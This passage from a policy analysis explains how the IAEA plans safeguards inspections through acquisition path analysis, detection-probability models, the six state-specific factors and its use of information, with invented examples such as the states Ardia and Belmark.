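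Under the Criteria, inspectors would have visited the plant and the reactor under separate rules, with some chance of noticing the first and third steps. Separately, a small shortfall of uranium at the plant may be a measurement error, and an odd entry in the reactor's operating records may be an innocent experiment. But a group that has both sites on one path has a reason to consider these findings together, and to look for a workshop and a reprocessing plant as well.

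Where a step happens also matters. In a second IAEA example, the state diverts spent fuel from its declared reactors, reprocesses it in a hot cell at its declared research reactor, and secretly converts the plutonium to metal. The IAEA can use accounting and inspections against the diversion, and inspections and design checks against the misuse of the hot cell. For the secret conversion, it depends on published information and, if the state has a protocol, complementary access. If the state instead reprocessed the fuel in a hidden building, even perfect monitoring of the hot cell would not detect it, so the group has to treat that as a different path.

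A state with a large nuclear industry can have many such paths, so the group ranks its technical objectives. It considers how capable the state is of following the path, how close the step comes to weapons material, how well the IAEA can detect the step, and how many paths share it. Reprocessing ranks high on the last criterion because nearly every route from irradiated uranium to a plutonium weapon goes through it. Considering how well the IAEA can detect a step helps it avoid spending money on hopeless searches, but can also draw effort back to declared plants, where detection is easiest, as happened in Iraq.

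The group chooses the measures only after that. Where possible, it names more than one for each objective so that it can compare their costs. The finished state-level approach is an internal document. The IAEA carries it out through a yearly plan, after consulting the state about the work on its territory.

### A narrower analysis under other agreements

Acquisition path analysis examines a whole country, so the IAEA can use it only where its mandate is that broad. For India, Israel and Pakistan, which have item-specific agreements, and for the five nuclear-weapon states, it uses diversion path analysis instead. This covers only how someone could remove material from a safeguarded facility or, if the agreement covers misuse, how they could misuse the facility.

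For the same research reactor under an item-specific agreement, the IAEA lists four paths: diverting the fresh fuel, the fuel in the core, or the spent fuel, and irradiating undeclared targets to make plutonium. Each path ends at the reactor. Under a CSA, the group would also ask where the state could reprocess the targets, and would plan a search for such a plant. India has never promised to put all its reprocessing under safeguards, so the IAEA has no mandate for a general search there.

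For a nuclear-weapon state, the IAEA gives the example of a centrifuge enrichment plant that the state has offered for safeguards and the agency has selected. The paths are the undeclared removal of natural uranium before enrichment, low enriched product, depleted uranium left over from enrichment, or uranium inside the centrifuges. The analysis does not cover what happens to the uranium afterwards, because the state may lawfully make weapons.

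### Estimating how long a path would take

Among states with a CSA, the paths differ mainly in how long they would take. Under the Criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might already have a secret plant. In path analysis, it instead estimates how long the particular state would need to build and run one.

A different group analyses each state, and two groups could give similar countries different estimates. In 2019 the Secretariat began a project to make the groups' work more uniform. In *Enhancing Consistency In The Development Of State-level Safeguards Approaches*, Renis and Aparo, writing as IAEA staff, connect the changes to the need for consistent and non-discriminatory treatment. For states with the broader conclusion, the agency finished the project in 2023 and its new internal procedure in 2024.

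The procedure gives every group the same model of an undeclared nuclear facility, with a standard capacity and a standard time for processing one significant quantity. It also lists the industry, equipment and knowledge a state would need to build and run such a facility. The IAEA says there is now a standard method for estimating how long a state would take to develop a capability it lacks, and another for how long it would take to misuse a reactor, enrichment plant or hot cell it already has. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define the model, including experts from Brazil, which refuses the protocol, and from Russia, which preferred the older system.

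The groups then sort the paths by how long the state would need to complete them. The IAEA calls a path near term if it would take two years or less, medium term if between two and five years, and long term if five years or more.

Suppose two states have the same research reactor, with a heat output of 25 megawatts. As a rule of thumb, a reactor makes at most about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so either state would need most of a year to make 8 kg. The first state has large hot cells and experienced chemists and could separate the plutonium within months, so its path is near term. The second would need four years to design, build and test a secret reprocessing plant. It could irradiate the targets during construction, so irradiation would add no time, but the whole path would still take more than four years, which makes it medium term. All else being equal, the IAEA would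 watch the first state's reactor more closely.

The 10-megawatt reactor would have to run at full power for at least 800 days, or more than two years, to make the same 8 kg. This path therefore could not be near term in either country, regardless of how skilled the chemists were.

Sorting paths into three categories hides small differences within each category and exaggerates them at the boundaries. A path changes category if its estimated length moves from 23 months to 25, although nobody can estimate the construction time of a hypothetical plant to within two months. Categories are still easier to apply consistently than exact dates, and the effort a path gets also depends on factors other than its length.

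### Coverage goals and performance targets

The IAEA then sets a coverage goal for each path, meaning how strong detection should be along the whole path. It sets higher goals for short paths and for paths that involve separated plutonium, high enriched uranium, or the misuse of enrichment or reprocessing. The goals also depend on the state's safeguards agreement and on the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state.

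To meet the coverage goal, the group gives each technical objective a performance target. The example would have one target for detecting missing uranium at the conversion plant, one for detecting misuse of the reactor, and one each for detecting the secret workshop and the secret reprocessing plant. The group then decides how often and how thoroughly to apply measures, considering which ones work and what they cost. It can combine tasks. Inspectors verifying spent fuel at the reactor can also look for signs of undeclared targets and visit a neighbouring facility on the same trip. Analysts at headquarters do much of the work on hidden steps, although complementary access also helps.

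Working out the number of visits needed to meet a performance target was difficult, and the IAEA (2018) listed the ability to derive the frequency and intensity of verification from such targets among its 15 most important capabilities to develop. It now has software for this, called Pathfinder. According to *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026), the program applies the coverage goals in a standard way and gives the evaluation group the minimum frequency and intensity of each measure. Three of the four developers who wrote the paper work at the IAEA, and the fourth works at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

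Several levels of management and a departmental committee review each approach before the head of the safeguards department approves it. By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states, all with the broader conclusion, and found that it changed the total number of inspections very little. The agency was still adapting the method for other states with a CSA and had not yet assessed whether it would suit states with other agreements.

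### How several weak checks add up

The IAEA has not published its coverage goals or performance targets, so the numbers below are illustrations rather than its standards.

Take the path through the conversion plant and the reactor. Suppose that the IAEA has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the missing uranium, a 50 per cent chance of detecting misuse of the reactor, and a 20 per cent chance of detecting the secret reprocessing. Assume for now that it has no chance of finding the workshop that makes the targets. If the three chances are independent, the state escapes notice only if all three checks fail. The chance of catching it somewhere on the path is

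1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Three modest checks together therefore give a 68 per cent chance of detection, higher than any one of them alone. If better satellite analysis also gave the IAEA a 20 per cent chance of finding the workshop, the total would rise to 74 per cent. Raising the chance at the reactor from 50 to 60 per cent would have the same effect, so the group could choose whichever was cheaper.

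The group can also work backwards from a coverage goal to the detection chance needed at each step. If the goal for this path were 90 per cent and all four steps had the same target, each would need a detection chance of only 44 per cent. The group could then turn the detection chance required at the reactor into an inspection schedule. If the required chance were 50 per cent a year and one unannounced visit had a 20 per cent chance of revealing undeclared targets, three visits a year would give 49 per cent, just below the requirement, and four would give 59 per cent.

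These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the checks are independent. The same government would be hiding every step, and if it is good at deceiving inspectors at the plant, it is probably good at deceiving them at the reactor. In the worst case, the two weaker checks succeed only when the check at the reactor also succeeds, and the chance of detection for the whole path drops from 68 per cent to 50. If the weaker checks instead tend to succeed when the others fail, the chance can be as high as 90 per cent.

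The formula also counts early and late detection equally. Governments have months or years to respond if an inspector notices the missing uranium. But if the IAEA discovers the reprocessing plant after it has separated 8 kg of plutonium, the state may be one to three weeks from finished weapon parts. The calculation therefore overstates the value of a plan that meets its coverage goal mainly at the last step.

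### A published model from Jülich

Outsiders cannot check the IAEA's own analyses, but they can examine a formal model that researchers at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, developed with partners at the request of an IAEA support programme. *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes how the model works.

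The model represents a state as a network. The points are forms of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or separated plutonium, and the lines between them are processes that turn one form into another. The state can divert material from a declared facility, misuse a declared facility, process material at a secret one, or import it secretly. If the state has no enrichment plant, the modellers delete the line for misusing one, but they always keep the line for secret enrichment, since any state might attempt it.

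Experts grade each process from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost, and the average becomes the length of the line. The IAEA's categories, by contrast, measure only time. A computer then finds every path to weapons material and adds up the lengths along each one. The program keeps the unattractive paths because a state might choose a difficult path if it knew nobody was watching that path.

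This leads to the last part of the model, which is a game between the state and the inspectors. The state chooses to comply or to follow one of the paths, and the inspectors choose which technical objectives to pursue. If β is the chance that the state escapes detection, the state's expected gain from a path is

dβ − b(1 − β),

where d is the value of success and b is the loss from being caught. Listner and colleagues set d at 1 for the shortest path and lower it in proportion for longer ones, so a path twice as long has a value of 0.5. If there are no false alarms, compliance gives the state 0. Cheating therefore fails to pay once the chance of detection exceeds d/(d + b). The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own, and from that it calculates how effective the safeguards are. It can also search for the cheapest plan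 that reaches a given level of effectiveness.

This example uses the Jülich group's formulas with invented numbers to show what the protocol does in such a model. Two states are alike except that only one has an Additional Protocol. Each could make plutonium with the four steps already described, or take uranium from the conversion plant, turn it into a gas at one secret site and enrich it at another. The experts' grades add up to 4 for the plutonium path and 5 for the enrichment path. A state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from the best path, so b is 1. The IAEA has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the missing uranium and a 50 per cent chance of detecting misuse of the reactor. Its chance of detecting each hidden step is 5 per cent without the protocol and 20 per cent with it.

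| Path | Detection needed to deter | Detection without protocol | Detection with protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium through the research reactor | 50% | 64% | 74% |
| Uranium through secret enrichment | 44% | 28% | 49% |

The protocol makes little difference to the plutonium path, because inspections at the reactor already deter the state from using it. The enrichment path has only one step at a declared facility. The state would gain by trying this path if there were no protocol, but it does better to comply once the protocol is in force. More inspections at the reactor could not have deterred the state from using the enrichment path, which does not pass through the reactor.

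This result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the state's loss from being caught were three times its gain from success, a 21 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter it from the enrichment path, and it would comply even without the protocol. The result also depends on the assumed jump from 5 to 20 per cent, for which there is no good evidence.

Listner and colleagues consider the chances of detection fairly easy to estimate for declared facilities, but they regard estimating them for secret facilities and imports as an unsolved problem. They propose four ways to approach it.

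The simplest way to estimate the chance of detecting a hidden plant is to borrow the figure from declared facilities. If a full set of inspections there gives a 90 per cent chance of detection, the estimate for a full set of searches for hidden plants is also 90 per cent, and the estimate for half the searches is 45 per cent. Almost nobody could test whether these estimates are right, and the experience in Iraq gives little reason to believe them.

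Another way to estimate the chance that a violation escapes detection is to divide the number of past violations that escaped it by the total number of past violations. There have been few violations to count, and the estimate will probably be too low because the records omit those that nobody ever discovered.

One can also divide the analysts' work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information, and estimate the chance of failure at each stage. This at least shows where to improve, though someone still has to supply the estimates. With a 10 per cent chance of failure at each of the five stages, the IAEA would miss 41 per cent of hidden activities.

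The remaining proposal uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely a secret activity is, given the evidence. The calculation requires a starting estimate, made before considering the evidence, of how likely the state is to cheat. Listner and colleagues note that a non-discriminatory method would have to give every state the same starting estimate, "although this hardly reflects reality".

Members of the group have since applied the model to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016) used the deal's terms and public information about them as inputs, and concluded that the model was useful for acquisition path analysis. They were assessing their own model, and it could be useful for organising the problem even if its detection figures were unreliable. The model's main advantage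 over a written expert assessment is that a critic can see each grade, change it and rerun the calculation.

### Does the analysis judge intent?

The IAEA says path analysis does not judge whether a state intends to follow any of the paths. This is right in a narrow sense, because the group doing the analysis can list a state's paths without asking whether its government is friendly, democratic or afraid of its neighbours. It lists paths for Canada just as it does for Iran, and a country with an excellent record can have a near-term path.

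The IAEA can also check many of the inputs. Inspectors can measure how much plutonium is in a store, verify a reactor's design, and compare the reactor's power with its operating records. Other governments report their exports of nuclear equipment, so the IAEA can check what a state says it has bought.

The estimates of time are less solid. The group can use the model facility to work out what a state would need, but it must still judge how much of that the state has and how quickly it could acquire the rest. For example, it must judge whether a factory that makes aircraft parts could make centrifuge rotors, or whether a university chemist who has separated milligrams of plutonium could run a plant that separates kilograms. Staff who distrust a government could easily assume that its engineers would work faster, even if they never mention its intentions. Standard times, shared software and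 committee reviews reduce this bias but cannot eliminate it.

A standard model protects states from arbitrary differences, but it can also leave out something important, and the omission is then repeated in every state's estimate. Analysts who considered only centrifuges, for example, would have missed Iraq's use of electromagnets to enrich uranium.

The coverage goals, and therefore the level of effort for a path, depend partly on the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state, as well as on the state's technical capability. The IAEA argues that this lets it "differentiate between States without discrimination", because it applies the same rule to every state. The conclusion reflects what inspectors found and how much the state let them see. It is not a judgment of the state's intent, as Ukraine's loss of it during the war showed.

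The Jülich model assumes that all states have the same motives and that any of them would cheat if the expected gain were large enough, so it doesn't require judging a particular government's intentions. This assumption is fair, but it is almost certainly wrong about the Netherlands or New Zealand. An inspectorate that treats all states this way will spend some of its money on countries that would never cheat. The alternative is for its staff to estimate which governments are likely to cheat, even though those governments sit on its Board.

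A state's capability can also change without any change in its intent. Suppose that a state without centrifuges needs six years to enrich enough uranium for a weapon, so the path is long term. It then develops an aerospace industry with precision machine tools, carbon fibre and several hundred good engineers. It has bought no uranium and broken no rule, but the same path might now take three years. Under the revised method the path becomes medium term, the coverage goal may rise, and the state may face closer verification because of its industrial growth.

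The IAEA can make this correction only if it notices the change. The revised method therefore requires the agency to reassess each state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing at intervals that depend on the performance targets. Between reassessments, the inspection plan relies on the old estimate. A state's declarations under an Additional Protocol may reveal the change early. Without them, the IAEA must infer the change from scientific papers, trade data and other countries' reports, and the estimate can stay out of date for longer.

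## The six state-specific factors and how they change inspections

A state's technical capability determines how quickly it could build a secret plant. It is also part of one of six characteristics that the IAEA considers when it plans inspections in a state. The IAEA calls these the state-specific factors:

1. the type of safeguards agreement in force, and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn about the state;
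2. the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities;
3. the technical capabilities of the national or regional system that accounts for nuclear material;
4. the IAEA's ability to use certain measures in the state;
5. the cooperation between the state and the IAEA;
6. the IAEA's experience of carrying out safeguards there.

The list first appeared in *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), a report by the IAEA's Director General. He assured the Board that staff assess the factors objectively, leave out politics and do not use them to "rate or grade" states. In 2014 the IAEA added that the list is exhaustive, so staff are not allowed to plan more inspections for a state because of, say, its alliances or form of government.

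The IAEA had used such characteristics long before it listed them. In its safeguards report for 1978, the Secretariat told the Board that it had analysed how well national accounting systems worked. Several of the factors also have support in the model CSA, which the IAEA published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 81 lists criteria that the IAEA must use when it decides how many routine inspections a facility gets and how thorough they are. It does not forbid other criteria, so the IAEA gave up some freedom when it limited its own list to six factors.

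The table shows which parts of the work each factor can affect, and which paragraphs of the model CSA best support its use.

| Factor | Work it can affect | Support in the model CSA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and conclusion | Objectives, choice of measures, annual plan, inspections, evaluation of results | 1 and 2 for the agreement, 78 for the conclusion |
| Fuel cycle and capabilities | Path analysis, setting and ranking of objectives | 2, 6 and 81(c) |
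| Accounting system | Inspections, evaluation of results | 7, 31 and 81(b) |
| Measures available | Choice of measures, annual plan | 6 and 84 |
| Cooperation | Annual plan, inspections | 3 and 81(b) |
| Experience | Choice of measures, annual plan, inspections, evaluation of results | 81(b), in part |

### Factors that change what the IAEA looks for

Agreements and conclusions are matters of record, because the IAEA reports both to the Board every year. The agreement determines what the IAEA must verify and which measures it may use. The conclusion affects how much of the path analysis the IAEA has to act on. If a state lacks the broader conclusion, each annual plan must pursue every technical objective on every plausible path. If a state has it, staff can select some of the objectives and paths for a given year and accept slower or less certain detection of some diversions, such as diversion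 of spent fuel from power reactors.

The model CSA does not mention the broader conclusion because it predates the first one, which the IAEA drew in 1999. The best legal support for using the broader conclusion is paragraph 78, which requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum consistent with effective safeguards, because the conclusion lowers that minimum.

Staff assess a state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities by considering its facilities, the material they hold and how that material moves between them. They also consider its nuclear research, its trade in nuclear material and equipment, and its ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants by itself. They use the state's own reports, other governments' export declarations, and published sources such as scientific papers. According to *Assessing States' Industrial Capabilities in Support of Safeguards State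 Evaluation* (2021), the IAEA has been assessing states' industry since the early 2000s, partly to estimate how long they would need to build secret nuclear facilities.

The IAEA uses all this in its path analysis and in ranking its objectives. If a state could build a centrifuge plant, for example, the IAEA might give higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

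The legal support is strong for nuclear facilities and weaker for general industry. Under paragraph 6, the IAEA should concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material readily usable in weapons. Under paragraph 81(c), it must consider the characteristics of the state's fuel cycle, "in particular" the facilities that contain safeguarded material. A government could fairly object that a factory making carbon fibre for aircraft is not part of its nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA's better argument is that paragraph 2 gives it the right and duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, which it can hardly do without some idea of what the state could build in secret.

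### Factors that change how the IAEA does the work

When assessing the accounting system, the IAEA considers whether the national or regional authority does its own inspections or audits and has its own verification equipment. It also checks whether the plants' accounting meets international quality standards and whether the reported measurements are as accurate as international targets require.

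A capable authority can save the IAEA work. The IAEA and Euratom, for example, have saved money through joint inspections, shared equipment and joint training. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work, but under paragraph 7 the IAEA must still make independent measurements. It needs them because a national authority is usually part of the government that the IAEA is checking. In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, a paper from the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, Cooley and Moran argue that the IAEA must therefore assume that such an authority would take part in any diversion by the state. They report that the IAEA had not yet worked out how to use national inspection records to save effort without weakening its own checks.

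Whether the IAEA can use a particular measure is usually a yes-or-no question. Such measures include inspections without notice and "mailbox" declarations, in which an operator deposits operating data that it cannot later change and inspectors check it on random visits. Another is remote monitoring, in which cameras and radiation detectors send their data to headquarters. At the end of 2013, the IAEA had 278 remote monitoring systems at 123 facilities in 22 states. But some countries' laws forbid sending such data abroad, and some sites are so far from an international airport that inspectors could hardly arrive unannounced. The IAEA then has to meet the same objective another way, which may mean more visits.

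Cooperation has five parts on the state's side. The IAEA considers whether:

- reports and declarations are complete and on time;
- inspectors get access and can do their work, such as taking samples;
- the state responds to questions about anomalies;
- it accepts the inspectors the IAEA proposes and gives them visas;
- it grants inspectors and IAEA equipment the legal privileges in the agreement.

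Paragraph 3 requires both the state and the IAEA to cooperate, so the IAEA also considers whether it has itself announced inspections, reported their results and answered the state's questions on time. Good cooperation can lead to shorter or fewer inspections.

The IAEA's experience in a state includes practical matters. Conditions in a pond may make spent fuel hard to verify, power cuts may stop the cameras, or the state may be slow to ship samples to the laboratory. War may keep inspectors away. Mayhew (2021), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, argues that if the IAEA knows inspectors cannot reach some sites, as in Libya during its civil war, it has to consider this when planning the next year. But inspectors may have less to do on site if a state lets operators put the IAEA's electronic seals on shipments.

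The IAEA's 2014 report cites no paragraph of the model CSA in support of this factor. The closest is paragraph 81(b), which covers how consistent a state's reports are with the IAEA's findings and how much material is unaccounted for.

These factors overlap. A late report can be evidence of a weak accounting office, poor cooperation and bad experience in the state. If staff scored each factor and added the scores, they could count the same delay three times. The IAEA publishes no such total, but staff must still ensure that one delay does not cause three separate increases in inspection.

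### From the factors to an inspection

In the state-level approach, the evaluation group records how often and how thoroughly to apply each measure relative to the others. The annual implementation plan schedules the measures for one calendar year. Staff can change the plan during the year, for example if a satellite image shows a building that is missing from the state's declaration. Afterwards they check whether the planned activities matched the objectives, whether inspectors carried them all out, and whether the results were good enough. If not, they may plan more activities.

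The IAEA consults the state before it changes what inspectors do there. They discuss the relevant factors, try out new measures and agree on practical details, usually in "subsidiary arrangements", the technical documents that accompany a safeguards agreement. The state should also send its facilities' operating schedules early in the year so the IAEA can plan around refuelling, maintenance and the annual inventory.

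But Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, which came out of a Russian-American expert dialogue, points out that state-level approaches are not available to anyone outside the Secretariat, including the state concerned. A government can learn how many inspections to expect and discuss some of the reasons, but it cannot compare its approach with its neighbour's. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a state that knew which paths the IAEA covered least could choose one of them. But it also means that states have to take the IAEA's word that it treats similar cases alike.

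States have some protection. Under paragraph 82, a government that thinks inspectors are concentrating too much on one facility can ask for consultations. It can also bring a question about the agreement's interpretation to the Board, and many such disputes can go to arbitration. The ceilings on routine inspection also still apply, so a reactor's limit of 50 person-days a year does not rise even if the state is uncooperative. If the IAEA needs more inspection time, it can seek a special inspection, which does not count towards the ceiling.

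However, the ceilings do little to prevent uneven treatment. The IAEA often stays so far below them that it could double its visits to one reactor, but not to an identical one, and still be within the limit for both.

### What survives of the Safeguards Criteria

For states without the broader conclusion, with or without an Additional Protocol, the Criteria are still the main basis for deciding how often and how thoroughly inspectors check declared facilities. The IAEA allows "some flexibility" in how it applies measures there, but in 2013 it told the Board that it did not expect the effort at declared facilities in a state with only a CSA to change from one year to the next. In these states the factors matter more for choosing techniques and for searching for undeclared activities, which the Criteria were never designed to guide.

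For states with the broader conclusion, the Criteria no longer determine how much the IAEA inspects. Inspectors still use parts of them as guidance, for instance on how to verify the inventory at a power reactor. Mayhew found that the IAEA had not updated the Criteria in years.

The IAEA had prepared state-level approaches for 132 states by the end of 2019, according to Bytchkov and Cooley. Only 27 of these states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement without an Additional Protocol, and all 27 had small quantities protocols. So the states at the centre of the argument over the Additional Protocol, such as Brazil and Egypt, did not yet have state-level approaches. The IAEA was still applying the uniform rules that critics of the new system prefer at their declared facilities.

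### The same reactor in two invented states

Suppose two imaginary countries, Ardia and Belmark, each have a 25-megawatt research reactor and a pond of spent fuel containing 16 kg of plutonium, or two significant quantities. Neither has a known reprocessing plant, and each would need about four years to build one in secret. They have the same fuel cycle, technical capabilities and possible paths to weapons material.

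Ardia has a CSA, an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion. It allows remote monitoring and sends its reports on time. Belmark has only a CSA. Its laws forbid sending camera data abroad, and its reports arrive two months late.

The workloads in the table are invented too, but they are consistent with the IAEA's timeliness goals and inspection ceilings.

| Work in one year | Ardia | Belmark | Reason for the difference |
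|---|---|---|---|
| Annual inventory check | 1 visit, 6 person-days | 1 visit, 6 person-days | No difference |
| Other routine inspections | 1 unannounced visit, 2 person-days | 3 scheduled visits, 12 person-days | Broader conclusion, remote monitoring |
| Extra checks of the operator's records | None | 8 person-days | Late reports |
| Complementary access | 1 visit, 2 person-days | Not available | Additional Protocol |
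| Camera data | Sent to headquarters | Collected during visits | Remote monitoring |
| **Total in the field** | **10 person-days** | **26 person-days** | |

Belmark gets the four visits a year that the Criteria require for spent fuel. In Ardia, one unannounced visit replaces three of the four because of the broader conclusion. Inspectors arrive in Belmark without an up-to-date report from the state, so two of them spend an extra day on each visit reconstructing the figures from the operator's records.

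The late reports account for 8 of the 16 additional days in Belmark. The government could bring its total down to 18 by reporting on time, without a new agreement. Bringing an Additional Protocol into force would at first add days, because the IAEA would add complementary access while continuing to inspect under the Criteria as it worked towards a broader conclusion. If complementary access took two person-days a year, the total would rise from 18 to 20. It might stay there for years, as the United Arab Emirates' long wait for a broader conclusion shows.

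Person-days in the field also understate the work on Ardia, because analysts at headquarters have to review its camera data and its declarations under the protocol. The remote system has the further advantage of reporting its own faults, so the IAEA would soon know if a camera in Ardia stopped working. In Belmark, a camera that failed just after a visit could stay off for three months before anyone noticed. But the IAEA depends more on the cameras in Ardia, because inspectors go there less often.

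### Can the IAEA assess the factors objectively?

According to Mayhew, member states argued little about three of the factors: the agreement and conclusion, the fuel cycle, and the measures available. The accounting system, cooperation and experience were more controversial. Several states objected that nobody can quantify cooperation, so a judgement about it could become a judgement about a state's intentions.

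Cooley and Moran looked for ways to quantify the factors and concluded that the general characteristics behind them "cannot be meaningfully quantified", though they thought indicators could be developed for some elements. They divide cooperation into nine areas and list 13 points to check for one of them, access for inspectors. These include whether inspectors can travel to a site without delay, whether a crane operator is available to move heavy items, and whether inspectors can take their notes away with them.

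Staff would then rate the state's practice on each point as good enough to recommend to other states, satisfactory, harmful to efficiency, or harmful to effectiveness. The overall result for each area is mainly a decision about what to do, such as taking no action, discussing improvements with the state, or offering training. To assess the IAEA's experience in a state, Cooley and Moran propose a worksheet of yes-or-no questions, such as whether inspectors can reach every region. If an answer reveals a problem, staff decide whether to change the plan for the whole state or for one facility.

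Cooley and Moran advise against combining the results into one score for each state. A score would need weights, and they expect political and cultural views to influence the choice of weights. A score would also be of little practical use, because a low one could mean that a state issues visas slowly or that it prevents inspectors from taking samples, and these problems need different responses.

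Mayhew considers cooperation measurable enough, because reports, replies and visas all have dates. This answers part of the objection, since a delay like the two months in Belmark's reports can be measured the same way for any state. But someone in the Secretariat still has to decide whether a two-month delay justifies eight extra days of inspection, or two, or none, and whether a prompt answer was honest. The IAEA has not published a rule for making these decisions.

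Another defence is that the disputed factors have a limited effect. Cooley and Moran argue that poor cooperation does not change a state's paths to weapons material, so it affects only the amount of work needed to meet the safeguards objectives, not the objectives or their priorities. A biased official could therefore add some inspection days in Belmark but could not make its reactor a higher priority.

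This limit is weaker than it seems, because a judgement about cooperation can delay the broader conclusion. Cooley and Moran also report that a number of states with Additional Protocols lack that conclusion because the IAEA found deficiencies in important areas of their cooperation. The conclusion affects priorities and determines whether the IAEA can stop using the Criteria for a state, so delaying it can have a large effect on inspections even if the judgement's direct effect is small.

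A different complaint about the accounting factor is that it discriminates against developing countries, which are the least likely to have advanced systems. Mayhew describes one state that was about to come under integrated safeguards and feared it would also lose the broader conclusion because of a weak accounting system. It kept the conclusion, and the IAEA does not treat any of the factors as a minimum requirement. The IAEA also helps states improve their systems and has sent advisory missions to do so since 2004.

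The complaint is still partly right, because two equally honest states with identical plants may face different amounts of inspection when one can afford better instruments and more staff. The IAEA could prevent this only by ignoring how reliable a state's figures are, but paragraph 7 requires it to take into account the technical effectiveness of the state's system.

More openness would make all these judgements easier to defend. Bytchkov and Cooley find it unclear how the IAEA assesses the factors and applies them to a particular state, and want it to report on this to member states. The PIR Center, a Russian think tank, also wants the IAEA to specify the factors more precisely. The IAEA has changed the template for its internal state evaluation reports to make staff address the factors explicitly. This lets reviewers inside the Secretariat compare different groups' reasoning, but governments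 still cannot.

### Can a state insist on its legal rights?

If cooperation affects inspections, a government may worry about being penalized for refusing something it has a right to refuse. The IAEA says it considers only the cooperation specified in the state's safeguards agreement. Cooley and Moran likewise do not count it as poor cooperation if a state declines to adopt an Additional Protocol or to update the old text of its small quantities protocol, because both steps are voluntary. On this reading, Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol does not count as poor cooperation.

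The rule is harder to apply where the agreement gives the state a choice. Under paragraph 9, a state can reject an inspector whom the IAEA proposes, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. Yet the IAEA lists accepting inspectors as a form of cooperation, without explaining how many rejections are too many. Paragraph 9 allows the Director General to refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections, which suggests that a refusal that would not impede them should not count against the state.

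A lawful refusal can also affect inspections through the other factors. Under paragraph 75, the IAEA may install its own monitoring equipment only if the state agrees. Belmark may therefore refuse remote monitoring without this counting as poor cooperation. But the IAEA then has one fewer measure available and must send inspectors to collect the camera data. A state without an Additional Protocol cannot receive the broader conclusion or the lighter schedule that may follow. Cooley and Moran would even have the IAEA consider whether a government has gone beyond its obligations as part of the agency's experience in that state.

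A state that does only what its agreement requires will therefore often get more inspections than one that does more. Belmark's refusal of the protocol and of remote monitoring would not, by itself, have added to what the old Criteria required, though Belmark may see a penalty when it compares itself with Ardia. Under those uniform rules, both reactors would have had four visits a year. If Belmark reported on time, it would still have those four visits and 18 person-days of inspection. The 8 extra days come from its late reports, which the agreement does not allow.

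## What information the IAEA may use to judge a state

Everything the IAEA plans for a state, from the list of paths to the number of visits, depends on what its staff know about that state. Most of their information comes from the state itself and from inspectors. A small part comes from other governments, some of it from their intelligence services. This part has caused most of the argument, because a government can use it to expose a rival's secret plant or to falsely accuse a rival of having one.

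### Who evaluates a state, and from what

The evaluation group that writes a state's inspection plan also checks throughout the year whether the information about that state is consistent. A country officer from the division that runs inspections there leads the group, which includes specialists in the state's type of fuel cycle. The IAEA's Statute forbids all of them to take instructions from any government, including their own.

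In 2014 the IAEA told its Board that the groups use three kinds of information.

| Kind | Examples | How staff check it |
|---|---|---|
| From the state | Accounting reports, plant designs, declarations under the Additional Protocol | Compare the reports with one another and with those of other states |
| From the IAEA's own work | Measurements, samples, camera recordings, seals | Look for biased instruments, mislabelled samples and contamination |
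| From open sources and third parties | Scientific papers, patents, trade data, commercial satellite images, tips from governments or individuals | Assess the source and the technical details, and look for support elsewhere |

Most of the information the IAEA receives comes from states' own reports. It was then receiving about 700,000 accounting entries and 2,100 protocol declarations a year, but only about 150 reports of nuclear-related purchase enquiries that suppliers had turned down. These counts are a poor guide to importance, because one tip that reveals an undeclared plant may matter more than many accounting entries for routine fuel shipments.

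Many of the checks are simple comparisons. If one state reports sending uranium abroad, another should report receiving it. If two states with protocols run a research project together, both should declare it. Staff also compare a state's reported stock of depleted uranium with the IAEA's directory of radiotherapy centres, because some hospital machines use the metal as shielding.

A state with a small quantities protocol and no Additional Protocol reports very little, so the IAEA group that evaluates it relies more on other states' export reports and on public sources.

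### From an inconsistency to the yearly conclusion

In a typical inconsistency, a scientific paper describes an experiment with uranium that the state's inventory does not list. Staff first check for a mistake on the IAEA's side, such as a laboratory error. If they find none, they ask the state for an explanation. The IAEA says it always begins its follow-up with these steps, and that it can resolve most concerns raised by third-party information. If the state's answer is inadequate, the IAEA can send inspectors, using complementary access where the state has an Additional Protocol. If it has credible signs of nuclear weapons work in a state with a CSA, it informs the Board.

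The group sets out its findings in a state evaluation report. Colleagues in the division review the report, and the division's director approves it. A departmental committee then examines it, and a separate section checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the conclusions for all states to the Board each year. The Board considers them and then authorises the IAEA to publish a summary.

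Only Secretariat staff review the evaluation itself, and the Board sees little more than the result. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection of papers by Russian and American experts, including Bytchkov and Cooley's, criticises this. It says the IAEA has not explained in detail how the groups avoid error and bias, or how the agency measures its success in searching for undeclared activities. It calls for the agency to describe publicly how it corroborates information from open sources and third parties.

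### The objection to third-party information

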